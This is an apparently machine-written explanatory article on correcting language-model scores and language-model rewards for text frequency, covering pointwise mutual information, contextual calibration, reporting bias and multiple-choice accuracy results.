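# Correcting Language-Model Scores for Text Frequency: Mutual-Information Scoring and Contextual Calibration

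## How frequency of mention enters a language model's scores and rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict each next piece of text from what came before. Researchers use these probabilities to choose among the answers to a test question, sort documents into categories, estimate whether an event is plausible, and reward software agents that learn by trial and error.

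In all of these uses the rating depends in part on how often people write about something, and that can differ a good deal from how often it happens. Take accidents in the kitchen. Most cooks spoil many meals and never start a fire, but it is the fire that gets into the newspaper, the insurance claim and the novel. A model that has only the written record to go by may therefore rate the fire as the likelier accident. (The example is an illustration, not a measurement.)

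Researchers have proposed several corrections that use the model's *prior* for an outcome, meaning the score the model gives that outcome when the prompt carries no information about the case at hand. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares an outcome's probability in context with its probability without that context. Contextual calibration replaces the real input with a placeholder such as "N/A" and adjusts for any bias in the resulting scores. Researchers devised these methods mostly to correct for common wording and common category labels. It is a separate question whether they also help with kitchen fires, where the distortion comes from what people choose to write about.

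### Scoring a string token by token

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt *c*, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To score a whole string, one notes the probability of its first token, appends that token to the prompt, notes the probability of the second, and so on to the end. The product of these numbers is the probability of the string. In practice one adds logarithms:

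log P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | c, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The result is the language-model score. Suppose the prompt is "While she was cooking," and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. With invented probabilities, three continuations might score as follows.

| Continuation | Token probabilities | Product | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| the kitchen caught fire | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.0006 | −7.4 |
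| the meal was ruined | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.04 | 0.000048 | −9.9 |
| the meal was spoilt | 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.002 | 0.0000024 | −12.9 |

"Ruined" and "spoilt" describe the same accident, so the three-point difference between their scores comes from word choice alone. The fire scores two and a half points higher than the ruined meal. That difference could reflect the phrase "caught fire", the habits of people who write about kitchens, or a real difference in risk, and we can't tell which from the score. Each additional token also lowers the score by adding another negative term.

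In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) scored sentences with this sum and found that word frequency and sentence length affected the models' scores but not people's plausibility ratings. They concluded that the raw probability of an event description cannot be used directly to measure its plausibility.

### From model to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each attempt, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that received higher rewards. Writing a formula for the reward is hard when the goal is something like "cook carefully". A language-model reward is instead taken from a language model's output.

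The most direct way to get a reward from a language model is to use the likelihood it assigns to a description of the outcome. A captioning program describes the state of the environment in a sentence, the model scores the sentence, and the score becomes all or part of the reward. Suppose a designer treats the score as an estimate of how probable each accident is and penalizes a kitchen robot in proportion. The robot will then work hard to prevent fires and take little care over the food. Some of that may be desirable, since a fire does more harm than a bad dinner, but harm belongs in the reward as a separate term, so that the designer chooses its size instead of leaving it to an error in the probability estimate.

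Another way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it whether an agent's behaviour met an objective. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (given as a few examples or a short description), a text rendering of what the agent did, and a question asking whether that behaviour met the objective. A hand-written parser turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. They tested this on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other accepts or rejects it, on matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and on a longer negotiation task. The resulting agents were more accurate than the baseline agents by an average of 35%.

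Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, where the model gives its most probable answer, so a preference for "Yes" changes the reward only when it is strong enough to overturn a "No". The agent then receives the full reward for the wrong behaviour. In the matrix games, they also ran a baseline called *No Objective*, which left the user's objective out of the prompt. This comes close to measuring the model's prior, but they used it only for comparison and did not correct the agent's reward.

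A language model can also propose the goals. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) introduced ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), in which the model generates suggested goals from a description of the agent's surroundings. A captioner describes what the agent then did, and a text encoder compares that description with the suggestions. The agent's reward is the similarity of the closest match if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. ELLM removes goals that the agent has already reached in the same episode. In a closed-form variant, the model answers whether the agent should pursue a given goal, and the goal counts only if "Yes" has a higher log-probability than "No".

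Du and colleagues tested the open-ended version in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Of the suggested goals, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable; 16.4% violated common sense and 13.6% ignored the context. The main risk from text frequency in this design is that the model will leave out useful goals, which then earn no reward. It may well suggest "put out the fire" more readily than "taste the sauce".

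Kwon and colleagues wanted the model's "commonsense priors about human behavior", and Du and colleagues wanted background knowledge from text to steer exploration away from pointless novelty. A correction that removed everything the model expects in advance would also remove those priors and that knowledge.

### Wording, labels and events

"Frequent in text" can mean that a phrase is common, that the name of a category is common, or that people write about an event more often than its real frequency warrants. Rewording helps to tell these apart. If "the meal was ruined" scores higher than "the meal was spoilt", the difference comes from the wording, since the event is the same. If a classifier favours the category "fire", renaming the category may remove the bias. But if people write often about kitchen fires and rarely about bad dinners, no reasonable paraphrase will remove the imbalance,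 because it comes from the subject matter.

Word frequency affects rewards as well as sentence scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models, which are language models retrained on human preferences to output a single number for a response. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as the answer. One distortion they found was that the models overvalued more frequent tokens, so training on human preferences does not by itself remove the effect of frequency. In the output probabilities of ordinary fine-tuned models, common tokens such as "The" and "A" also tended to rank highest, though they acknowledge that a different prompt might have helped.

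The first well-known figures for category labels come from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-3 as a classifier by comparing the probabilities it gave to the class names. One of the datasets, DBPedia, has equal numbers of texts on fourteen topics, so an accurate classifier would predict each topic about equally often. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When the prompt contained no worked examples, how often GPT-3 predicted each class correlated with how often the class name occurs in Google's Ngram counts (r = 0.67). Zhao and colleagues call this preference for answers that were frequent in the training text *common token bias*.

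With only fourteen labels, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for that correlation at roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Even if the estimate of 0.67 is exact, label frequency accounts for only 45% of the variation between classes (0.67 squared). The result is still useful because the classes are equal in size, which rules out the explanation that GPT-3 was merely matching the real proportions.

Over-reporting of events in text was described before large language models existed. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named the discrepancy between reality and its description in text *reporting bias*. They were writing for people who extracted general knowledge from text by counting, assuming that a statement found more often is more likely to be true. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034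 times, "hugged" 610,040 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.

Such counts include every use of a word, even figurative ones, and they depend on the method. When Gordon and Van Durme used Knext, a program that extracts general statements from sentences, mentions of breathing outnumbered mentions of murder 41,215 to 16,890, partly because Knext discards any mention of murder without a stated victim. Their figures on crashes are stronger evidence because they compare mentions with official US travel statistics. The last column below shows mentions per crash.

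| Vehicle | Crashes, 2006 | Miles per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The *reporting rate* of an event is the number of mentions per occurrence. These values are rough, since web authors also write about other years and countries, but that could explain only part of the roughly 18,000-fold gap between aeroplanes and cars. A reader who judged danger by mentions would rank flying above motorcycling, although a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as an aeroplane to crash per mile travelled.

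Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits of communication. People leave out what the listener already knows or can infer, a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, and they dwell on what interests them. Both habits make people more likely to write about the kitchen fire, because it is unexpected and matters a great deal to those involved. The bias also varies with genre, so a cookery forum and a local newspaper will report the same kind of accident at different rates. The bias is not always a fault. A program that analyses grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in sentences, regardless of how often real cats meow.

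### Whether newer models still show the effect

Larger training sets do not obviously help, because the people who write the text keep the same habits. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found this for models that combine images and text. Captions seldom state where objects are or how many there are. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of billions of images, contain real spatial reasoning. More data and larger models did not produce the missing skills by default, but annotations collected specifically to state the obvious did help. They studied what writers leave out rather than what writers over-report.

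The evidence for recent commercial models is suggestive. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong action. In their motivating example, a car wash is 50 metres away, and many models advise walking because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to be there. DeepSeek V3.2 erred on 36.4% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2%, GPT-5.2 on 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 3.6%.

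Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut that is frequent in the training text and overrides the decisive detail in the prompt. But they did not measure those frequencies, and in their mathematical argument they largely assume the point at issue, that once the model is choosing between two candidates, the prompt does little to shift its preference. In a companion test on telling similar scientists apart, every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which counts against the simplest version of their explanation. That leaves a narrower claim about particular associations, such as the one between short distance and walking. The error rates apply to questions designed as traps.

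In Llama and Qwen3 models, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that a larger gap in training frequency raised the odds of a colour error, although it predicted individual errors only weakly. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through its stages of training and found that most of the default answers that persist across rewordings were already present after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from raw text. That study concerns default opinions rather than frequency itself, but it suggests that later training is unlikely to fix the problem, which is one reason to correct the scores outside the model.

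### What calibration means here

Here, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues, calibration means removing a constant offset from a model's scores, much like zeroing a kitchen scale. The scores can still be wrong for other reasons. In much of machine learning, "calibrated" instead describes a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 70% of the cases to which it gives 70%.

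The corrections run the model a second time without the details of the case and use the resulting score as the model's prior for each outcome. They then divide the original probability by the prior, or subtract the log prior from the log probability, so that an outcome ranks high only if the details made it more likely.

Before Gordon and Van Durme's paper, Gordon and Schubert had used PMI between a subject and what the text says of it to help decide whether a statement holds for all, most or some members of a class. For body parts, a hand-written rule had to override PMI, because text rarely mentions that a person has a spleen, though nearly everyone does. Gordon and Van Durme report that where no such rule applied, as with statements about people's possessions, the results were still subject to reporting bias.

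## Theory: what dividing by a prior removes and what it leaves

For a context *x* and an outcome *y*, the formula for pointwise mutual information is

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

A PMI of zero means the context makes no difference to the outcome's probability. A positive value means the outcome is more probable in this context than in general, and a negative value means it is less probable. Suppose one cooking accident in a thousand is a fire, but the share rises to one in a hundred when the cook has left oil on the heat. The ratio, which statisticians call the *lift*, is then 10, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 2.3. A fire is still unlikely despite the lift of 10, since 99 in 100 of these accidents are something else.

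### Origins and symmetry

The measure comes from information theory. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, took the definition from a 1961 work by Robert Fano and used it to help dictionary-makers find words that belong together. One of their tables lists the things people drink in 44 million words of Associated Press news. A parser had extracted about 4.1 million subject-verb-object combinations from the text, 660 of them with "drink" as the verb. "Martinis" occurred with "drink" three times and scored 12.6 (in logarithms to base 2), while "water" occurred with it 43 times and scored only 7.2.

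These scores imply that "martinis" was an object only three times in the whole collection, always of "drink", while "water" was an object about 1,800 times, mostly of other verbs. PMI ranks the drinks by how likely the verb is to be "drink" given the object, so it puts "martinis" above "water" even though "water" is a much more common object of "drink".

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of *x* and *y* together is both P(y | x) × P(x) and P(x | y) × P(y), and rearranging gives

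log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ] = log [ P(x | y) / P(x) ]

When we compare several outcomes in the same context, P(x) is the same for all of them. Ranking outcomes by PMI therefore means ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the context given the outcome.

Researchers on dialogue systems used this property to discourage dull replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, observed that chatbots gave safe answers such as "I don't know" whatever the user had said, and proposed using mutual information as the objective instead of the probability of the reply given the message. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "I don't know" is a probable reply to most questions, but the question is hard to guess from it because it can answer anything. Similarly, the spoilt meal can follow from almost any cooking lapse,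 so it is poor evidence of which one occurred.

The symmetry is exact for a single joint distribution over contexts and outcomes. It holds only approximately for a language model, because the model reads left to right and putting the outcome before the context produces a different text. Order matters even in word counts. Church and Hanks found "doctors" shortly before "nurses" 99 times and shortly after it 10 times, and kept the asymmetry in their measure because they thought it informative.

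### Why rare outcomes score high

A probability cannot exceed 1, so P(y | x) / P(y) cannot exceed 1 / P(y), and

PMI(x, y) ≤ −log P(y)

If 999 in 1,000 cooking accidents are spoilt meals, the PMI of a spoilt meal cannot exceed 0.001, even in a context that makes it certain. The PMI of a fire, which happens in 1 in 1,000 accidents, can reach 6.9. PMI is symmetric, so it cannot exceed −log P(x) either. The martinis are at that limit, which is log₂ (4,112,943 / 660) = 12.6 for "drink", so no other object of the verb could have scored higher, however often it appeared.

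Errors in the prior make the preference for rare outcomes worse. Suppose the correct prior for an outcome is 0.000002 and the model gives 0.000001. This error doubles the ratio, but an error of the same size in a prior of 0.1 would barely change it. The model also has less training text for rare strings, so its relative errors on them are likely to be larger.

Picking the highest score favours outcomes whose priors the model underestimates. For example, if 100 rare outcomes are unrelated to the context, the correct PMI of each is zero. If the model's log prior for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 2.5 on average, as if the context had made that outcome twelve times as probable. If the standard deviation were 0.1, as it might be for common outcomes, the highest score would correspond to a factor of only 1.3.

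Church and Hanks warned that their measure becomes unstable at very small counts, and for most of their analysis they ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer. King and Flanigan (2023) used a similar safeguard in *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, where a language model turns customers' requests, such as a hotel booking, into database entries. They set a minimum of between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for the prior, because the model's estimates could be very low when a request contained an unusual value. A minimum of 10⁻⁵ caps the PMI at 11.5. This limits how much a tiny denominator can inflate the score but does not remove the bias towards rare outcomes whose priors are above the minimum.

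### A prior for the task at hand

The formula needs a value for P(y), and it is not obvious how to get one from a language model. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found in *Surface Form Competition* that estimates made by scoring the answer with no text before it "vary wildly". GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not built to give the unconditional probability of a fragment from the middle of a document, and many possible answers are extremely rare on the web.

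Their remedy was *domain-conditional PMI*, which takes the prior after a short string that sets only the type of task:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | domain) ]

They called this string the domain premise. In one of their examples, the context is "The bar closed because" and the continuations are "it was crowded" and "it was 3am". The domain premise is the word "because", so the denominator measures how probable each continuation is as a reason for an unspecified event. For a set of common-sense questions, the domain premise was "? the answer is:".

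The choice of domain premise determines what the division removes. If the premise already mentioned the oil on the heat, the division would remove the effect of that detail, which is what we want to measure. If the premise were identical to the context, every outcome would score zero. A very broad premise brings back the unstable estimates that Holtzman and colleagues were trying to avoid.

They designed the method for *surface form competition*, the splitting of probability among different strings that express the same answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but it prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A.", because hardly anyone writes the country's name that way. To see why division helps, split the probability of a string into the probability of its meaning, *g*, and the probability that a writer who means *g* chooses this wording:

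P(y | x) / P(y | domain) = [ P(g | x) / P(g | domain) ] × [ P(y | g, x) / P(y | g, domain) ]

If the choice of wording does not depend on the context, the last factor is 1 and the preference for one wording over another cancels. In the invented kitchen scores above, "the meal was ruined" was 20 times as probable as "the meal was spoilt". If the same 20-to-1 preference holds after the domain premise, the two strings get equal PMI. This is an advantage over the raw score, and it needs no list of synonyms.

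Dividing by the prior leaves the lift of the meaning, which can rank answers differently from the probability of the meaning. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) note that PMI is not guaranteed to pick the answer with the highest total probability across all its synonyms. They also describe how the division makes questions compete for each answer, where wordings competed before, because an answer that the model treats as correct for many different questions gets an artificially low score. The ratios can also exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. They could in principle be rescaled to add up to 1 over all possible strings, but Wiegreffe and colleagues think this would take too much computation and be unreliable, since models estimate the probabilities of unlikely strings poorly.

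### Contextual calibration is the same division

Contextual calibration looks different on paper. Zhao and colleagues start from a general linear correction, in which a matrix **W** multiplies the vector of label probabilities **p** and a vector **b** shifts the result. They set **b** to zero and

**W** = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹

where **p**_cf holds the label probabilities for a content-free input. A diagonal matrix of this kind divides each entry of **p** by the matching entry of **p**_cf. The corrected score of label *i* is therefore pᵢ / p_cf,ᵢ, and the method picks the label with the highest score.

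With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a film review a 58% probability. The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label changes to negative. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

Now let the content-free prompt be the domain premise. Zhao and colleagues rescale the label probabilities to add up to 1 before they divide. If Z(x) is the total probability that the model gives to all the labels after the context, and Z(domain) the total after the domain premise, then

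pᵢ / p_cf,ᵢ = [ P(yᵢ | x) / P(yᵢ | domain) ] × [ Z(domain) / Z(x) ]

The last factor is the same for every label, so it cannot change their order. Contextual calibration and domain-conditional PMI pick the same label.

Holtzman and colleagues compared mutual-information scoring and contextual calibration as rival methods, taking the figures for contextual calibration from Zhao and colleagues' paper. But the two formulas agree when the prompts and placeholders are the same, so any difference between the results must come from those choices. Zhao and colleagues average over several placeholders. They also keep any worked examples in the content-free prompt, so their prior includes the model's tendency to repeat the labels of those examples, which a prior computed from a domain premise alone does not correct.

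The equivalence holds for the choice of label, but not for every number that might be used as a reward. The general correction that Zhao and colleagues start from ends with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. If the model rates a review 99% positive with the prompt above, rescaling the two ratios to add up to 1 gives 98% positive, but putting them through a softmax gives 83%. Both pick "positive", but an agent rewarded with the number would receive noticeably less with the softmax.

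Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the content-free probabilities (not their logarithms) from the original ones. Subtraction worked better when the model writes its answer freely, where the correction applies to about 50,000 possible tokens, while division worked better for classification. They do not explain the difference, but a plausible cause is that many of the 50,000 tokens have tiny content-free probabilities, and dividing by a tiny number can give a large score to a token that is still very unlikely. For example, if a token's probability is one in a billion with the content-free input and one in a million with the real input, the ratio is 1,000, but the difference is only about one in a million.

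### Division as a change of prior

Statisticians had met a similar problem before language models. A medical study may deliberately recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and a classifier trained on its data will then overestimate the disease in a population where few people have it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard formula for correcting the outputs:

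P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × P_new(y) / P_old(y)

The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier learned from data in which half the people were sick, but only 1% of the population is sick. If it gives a patient a 90% probability of disease, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.018 for disease and 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.5 = 0.198 for health. The corrected probability of disease is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%.

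The formula assumes that the study and the population can differ only in the proportions of the classes. Sick people in the population, for example, must have the same spread of symptoms as sick people in the study.

PMI is the special case in which P_old(y) is the model's prior for each outcome and the new prior is the same for every outcome. A constant new prior doesn't affect the ranking, which leaves P(y | x) / P(y). Dividing by the prior therefore adjusts the scores to a setting where all outcomes are equally common. Even if the model's probabilities are otherwise sound, the outcome with the highest PMI is guaranteed to be the most probable only if the outcomes really are equally common.

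That holds by design in many test collections, including DBPedia, whose fourteen topics are equal in size. In *GEN-Z*, Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) classify a text by the probability that the model gives it after a description of each label. By the symmetry above, this ranks the labels as PMI does. Bayes' rule would multiply this probability by the label's prior, but they explicitly assume that all labels are equally likely, so they drop the prior and leave unequal priors to future work.

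When a model judges whether an agent has met an objective, dividing by the prior for "Yes" and "No" amounts to assuming that half of all attempts succeed, which is doubtful. Suppose the corrected scores favour "Yes" by two to one, but the agent is a beginner and only 5% of its attempts succeed. The odds of success are then 2 × 5/95, or about 0.1, so the answer should be "No".

### Partial correction

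Between no correction and full division lies a range of compromises, which a strength parameter β controls:

score = log P(y | x) − β log P(y | domain)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary language-model score, and with β = 1 it is domain-conditional PMI. King and Flanigan call their version PMI^β. They note that only β = 1 gives true PMI, but they found values between 0 and 1 more effective in practice. They also mention that Daille scaled PMI in 1994 to extract technical terms. Li and colleagues had used a parameter λ in the same role for chatbot replies, where penalizing common text also penalized fluent text.

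Splitting log P(y | x) into two parts shows what the compromise consists of:

score = (1 − β) log P(y | x) + β log [ P(y | x) / P(y | domain) ]

This is a weighted average of the raw score and the PMI. It also ranks outcomes the same way as the formula of Saerens and colleagues for changing the prior, if the new prior is proportional to P(y | domain) raised to the power 1 − β. At β = 0.5, each outcome's new prior is proportional to the square root of its old one, so an outcome that was 100 times as probable as another under the old prior is 10 times as probable under the new one.

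A partial correction keeps some of the model's expectations, which may be why it works better than full division in some tasks. It also makes errors in very small denominators less harmful, since an error that doubles the ratio adds only β × 0.7 to the score. But it adds no information about the world. For β between 0 and 1, it only makes the model's own prior more even, without changing the order of the outcomes in that prior.

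### Over-reported events

The derivation above showed that wording cancels if writers' choice of words does not depend on the context. One might hope for the same with events that people write about too often. Holtzman and colleagues cite Gordon and Van Durme's work on reporting bias as one of the problems that domain-conditional PMI aims to adjust for, while acknowledging that the method remains subject to the limits and biases of the model. Whether it can adjust for reporting bias depends on how text frequencies relate to frequencies in the world. (The derivation that follows, with its numbers, is the author's own.)

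Take two kinds of cooking accident, fires and spoilt meals, and let the *odds* be the probability of a fire divided by the probability of a spoilt meal. Let O(x) be the true odds in context *x*. Let r(x) be the relative reporting rate in that context, which is the number of mentions per fire divided by the number of mentions per spoilt meal. The odds in text are then

T(x) = O(x) × r(x)

and likewise T(d) = O(d) × r(d) for the domain *d* of cooking accidents in general. Assume that the model has learned the text odds perfectly and that wording makes no difference. The difference between the PMI of a fire and the PMI of a spoilt meal is the logarithm of

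T(x) / T(d) = [ O(x) / O(d) ] × [ r(x) / r(d) ]

If the relative reporting rate is the same in the context as in the domain, the last factor is 1 and the reporting bias cancels, however large it is. But the denominator also contains O(d), the true base rate expressed as odds, so the division removes the base rate from the answer too.

Suppose fires make up 0.001 of all cooking accidents and spoilt meals the other 0.999. After someone has left oil on the heat, the shares are 0.01 and 0.99. Suppose also that writers mention a given fire 100 times as often as a given spoilt meal. The middle column below gives the result, and the right-hand column repeats the calculation with this ratio lowered to 20 in the oil context.

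| Quantity (odds of fire to spoilt meal) | Reporting rate 100 throughout | Reporting rate 20 after oil |
|---|---|---|
| True odds in the domain | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| True odds after oil | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Text odds in the domain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Text odds after oil | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of text odds (PMI) | 10.1 | 2.02 |
| Ratio × true odds in the domain | 0.0101 | 0.0020 |

With a constant reporting rate, the ratio of 10.1 is exactly the factor by which the oil raises the true odds of a fire, but it is far too high as an estimate of the odds themselves. The true probability of a fire after oil is 1%, while the raw text odds correspond to a probability of 50% and the corrected odds to 91%.

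The correction has therefore made the estimate worse. The raw odds were wrong by a factor of 100, the reporting rate, whereas the corrected odds are wrong by a factor of 999, the number of spoilt meals for each fire. When the reporting rate is constant, dividing by the prior brings the odds closer to the truth only if the outcomes differ less in their real frequency than in how readily people report them.

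The US figures quoted earlier imply about 52,000 car crashes per aeroplane crash and a relative reporting rate of about 18,000. If a model's scores followed the text counts, dividing by its prior would make the scores for the two kinds of crash equal, replacing an 18,000-fold error with a 52,000-fold one. Division helps a little with murder and breathing. "Murdered" was about four times as frequent as "breathed", so dividing by those frequencies would score the two equally, even though breathing is far more common than murder.

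No positive β corrects the kitchen example. Even in text, a fire is the less probable outcome in the domain, so any positive β raises its odds, which are already too high. Correcting the odds would require a β of −2, which means adding twice the log prior instead of subtracting any of it, and one could not infer that value from the model's scores.

No formula can recover the true odds from these two scores alone, because different worlds can produce the same scores. Suppose that in another world fires make up one cooking accident in eleven, people report both kinds of accident at the same rate, and leaving oil on the heat raises the odds of a fire to 1.01. The text odds would match those in the example, 0.10 in the domain and 1.01 after oil, so a model trained on either world's text would give the same scores. The model's prior contains the product of the base rate and the reporting rate,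 and separating them requires other information.

### Restoring the base rate

If the reporting rate is constant, the only additional number needed is the true odds in the domain. Multiplying the ratio of 10.1 by those odds, 0.001, gives the correct answer, 0.0101. This is again the formula of Saerens and colleagues, with the real base rate as the new prior instead of a uniform one. The odds could come from insurance records or a fire service's statistics. Some of those statistics are in the model's training text, but getting the model to recall a published figure is different from inferring its prior from the probability of a sentence.

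Saerens and colleagues also offer a method for when the new base rate is unknown. It starts from the old priors, corrects the classifier's output for every new case, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the priors, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a neural network on artificial data with two classes of equal size and tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of the cases. When the true share was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share gave 94.0%.

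This method is promising for a language-model reward only if the new cases are sampled from real events, not from what people write about them. It could use a kitchen robot's complete log of accidents to estimate how often fires happen in that kitchen, but with newspaper stories about kitchens it would estimate how often newspapers write about fires. It also assumes that the initial probabilities are reasonably accurate and that each class looks the same in the old and new data. Reporting bias can make both assumptions false.

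In the right-hand column of the table, the reporting rate depends on the context. The relative rate falls from 100 in the domain to 20 after oil, perhaps because a fire is less surprising there and so less newsworthy. The ratio is now 2.02, although the oil still raises the true odds tenfold. Multiplying by the true base-rate odds gives 0.0020, a fifth of the correct value. The remaining error is a factor of exactly r(x) / r(d), and knowing the base rate does not reduce it.

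The error can just as easily be an overestimate. People seldom write that someone left a pan of oil on the stove unless something happened as a result, so the relative reporting rate after oil may well be higher than in the domain. If it were 500, the same calculation would overestimate the odds of a fire fivefold. Gordon and Van Durme's account of reporting bias gives little reason to expect a constant rate, since what counts as unexpected or interesting depends on the circumstances.

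### When to use lift and when to use likelihood

Lift is the right quantity when the question is about the connection between a context and an outcome. A lexicographer who wants to know which nouns belong with "drink" learns more from "martinis" than from "water". Lift also suits choosing a chatbot's reply, which should fit the particular message it answers. It can be used to judge an action by its consequences as well. If a robot leaves oil on the heat and the odds of a fire rise tenfold, that rise is a good measure of what the robot did wrong, even though fires are rare. Lift often suits multiple-choice tests too, because their writers do not choose correct answers in proportion to how common those answers are.

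Likelihood, the probability of the outcome in the context, is the right quantity for predicting what will happen and for deciding how much effort to put into each precaution. Suppose the robot's designer rates a fire as bad as 50 spoilt meals. The true odds of a fire against a spoilt meal after oil are 0.0101, so the expected harm from fires is 50 × 0.0101, or about half, of the expected harm from spoilt meals. If both kinds of precaution are equally effective, the robot should put somewhat more effort into preventing spoilt meals. Using the raw text odds would make fires about 50 times as important as spoilt meals, and using the odds after dividing by the prior would make them about 500 times as important.

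## Multiple-choice experiments with mutual-information scoring

Holtzman and colleagues ran the first large test of mutual-information scoring, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. Each question has a known right answer, so researchers can compare the same model's accuracy with and without the division.

The opening example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life. It asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath", "puddle", "cup" and "coffee cup". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model is far more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. The probability assigned to "bathtub" doesn't count toward "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. Dividing by each option's prior probability compensates for this, because the prior for "whirlpool bath" is very small.

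Holtzman and colleagues wrote a domain premise by hand for each test, usually by keeping the end of the prompt. The premise was "because" or "so" for questions about causes and effects, "The story continues:" for story endings, and "the answer is:" for science questions. Writing a premise requires no answer key or training data.

They compared domain-conditional PMI with three simpler scores:

- The *raw* score is the probability of the answer after the question.
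- The *length-averaged* score is the log-probability divided by the number of tokens, so that long answers do not lose merely for being long. It would change nothing in the invented kitchen example, where all three continuations have four tokens.
- The *unconditional* score is the prior by itself. It ignores the question and serves as a check on whether the question matters at all.

### Gains and losses

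The experiment covered 16 splits of 13 datasets, with four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. In seven of the splits, the model chose from a fixed set of labels, such as "yes" and "no". In the other nine, each question had its own options. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on those nine splits. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Test | Guessing | Unconditional | Raw | Length-averaged | PMI | PMI minus raw |
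|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | +24.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | +5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | +5.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50 | 51.9 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 | +4.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 | +4.0 |
| RACE-High (English exams) | 25 | 22.2 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.7 | +1.3 |
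| RACE-Middle (English exams) | 25 | 22.5 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | −4.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | −10.2 |

PMI has the highest accuracy on six of the nine tests. Holtzman and colleagues report that over all 16 splits it came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87%, depending on the model. Its average accuracy on the nine tests is 62.2%, compared with 61.6% for length-averaging and 58.7% for the raw score. Its lead over length-averaging is small because it scores almost 24 points lower on HellaSwag, which cancels most of its gains on the other tests.

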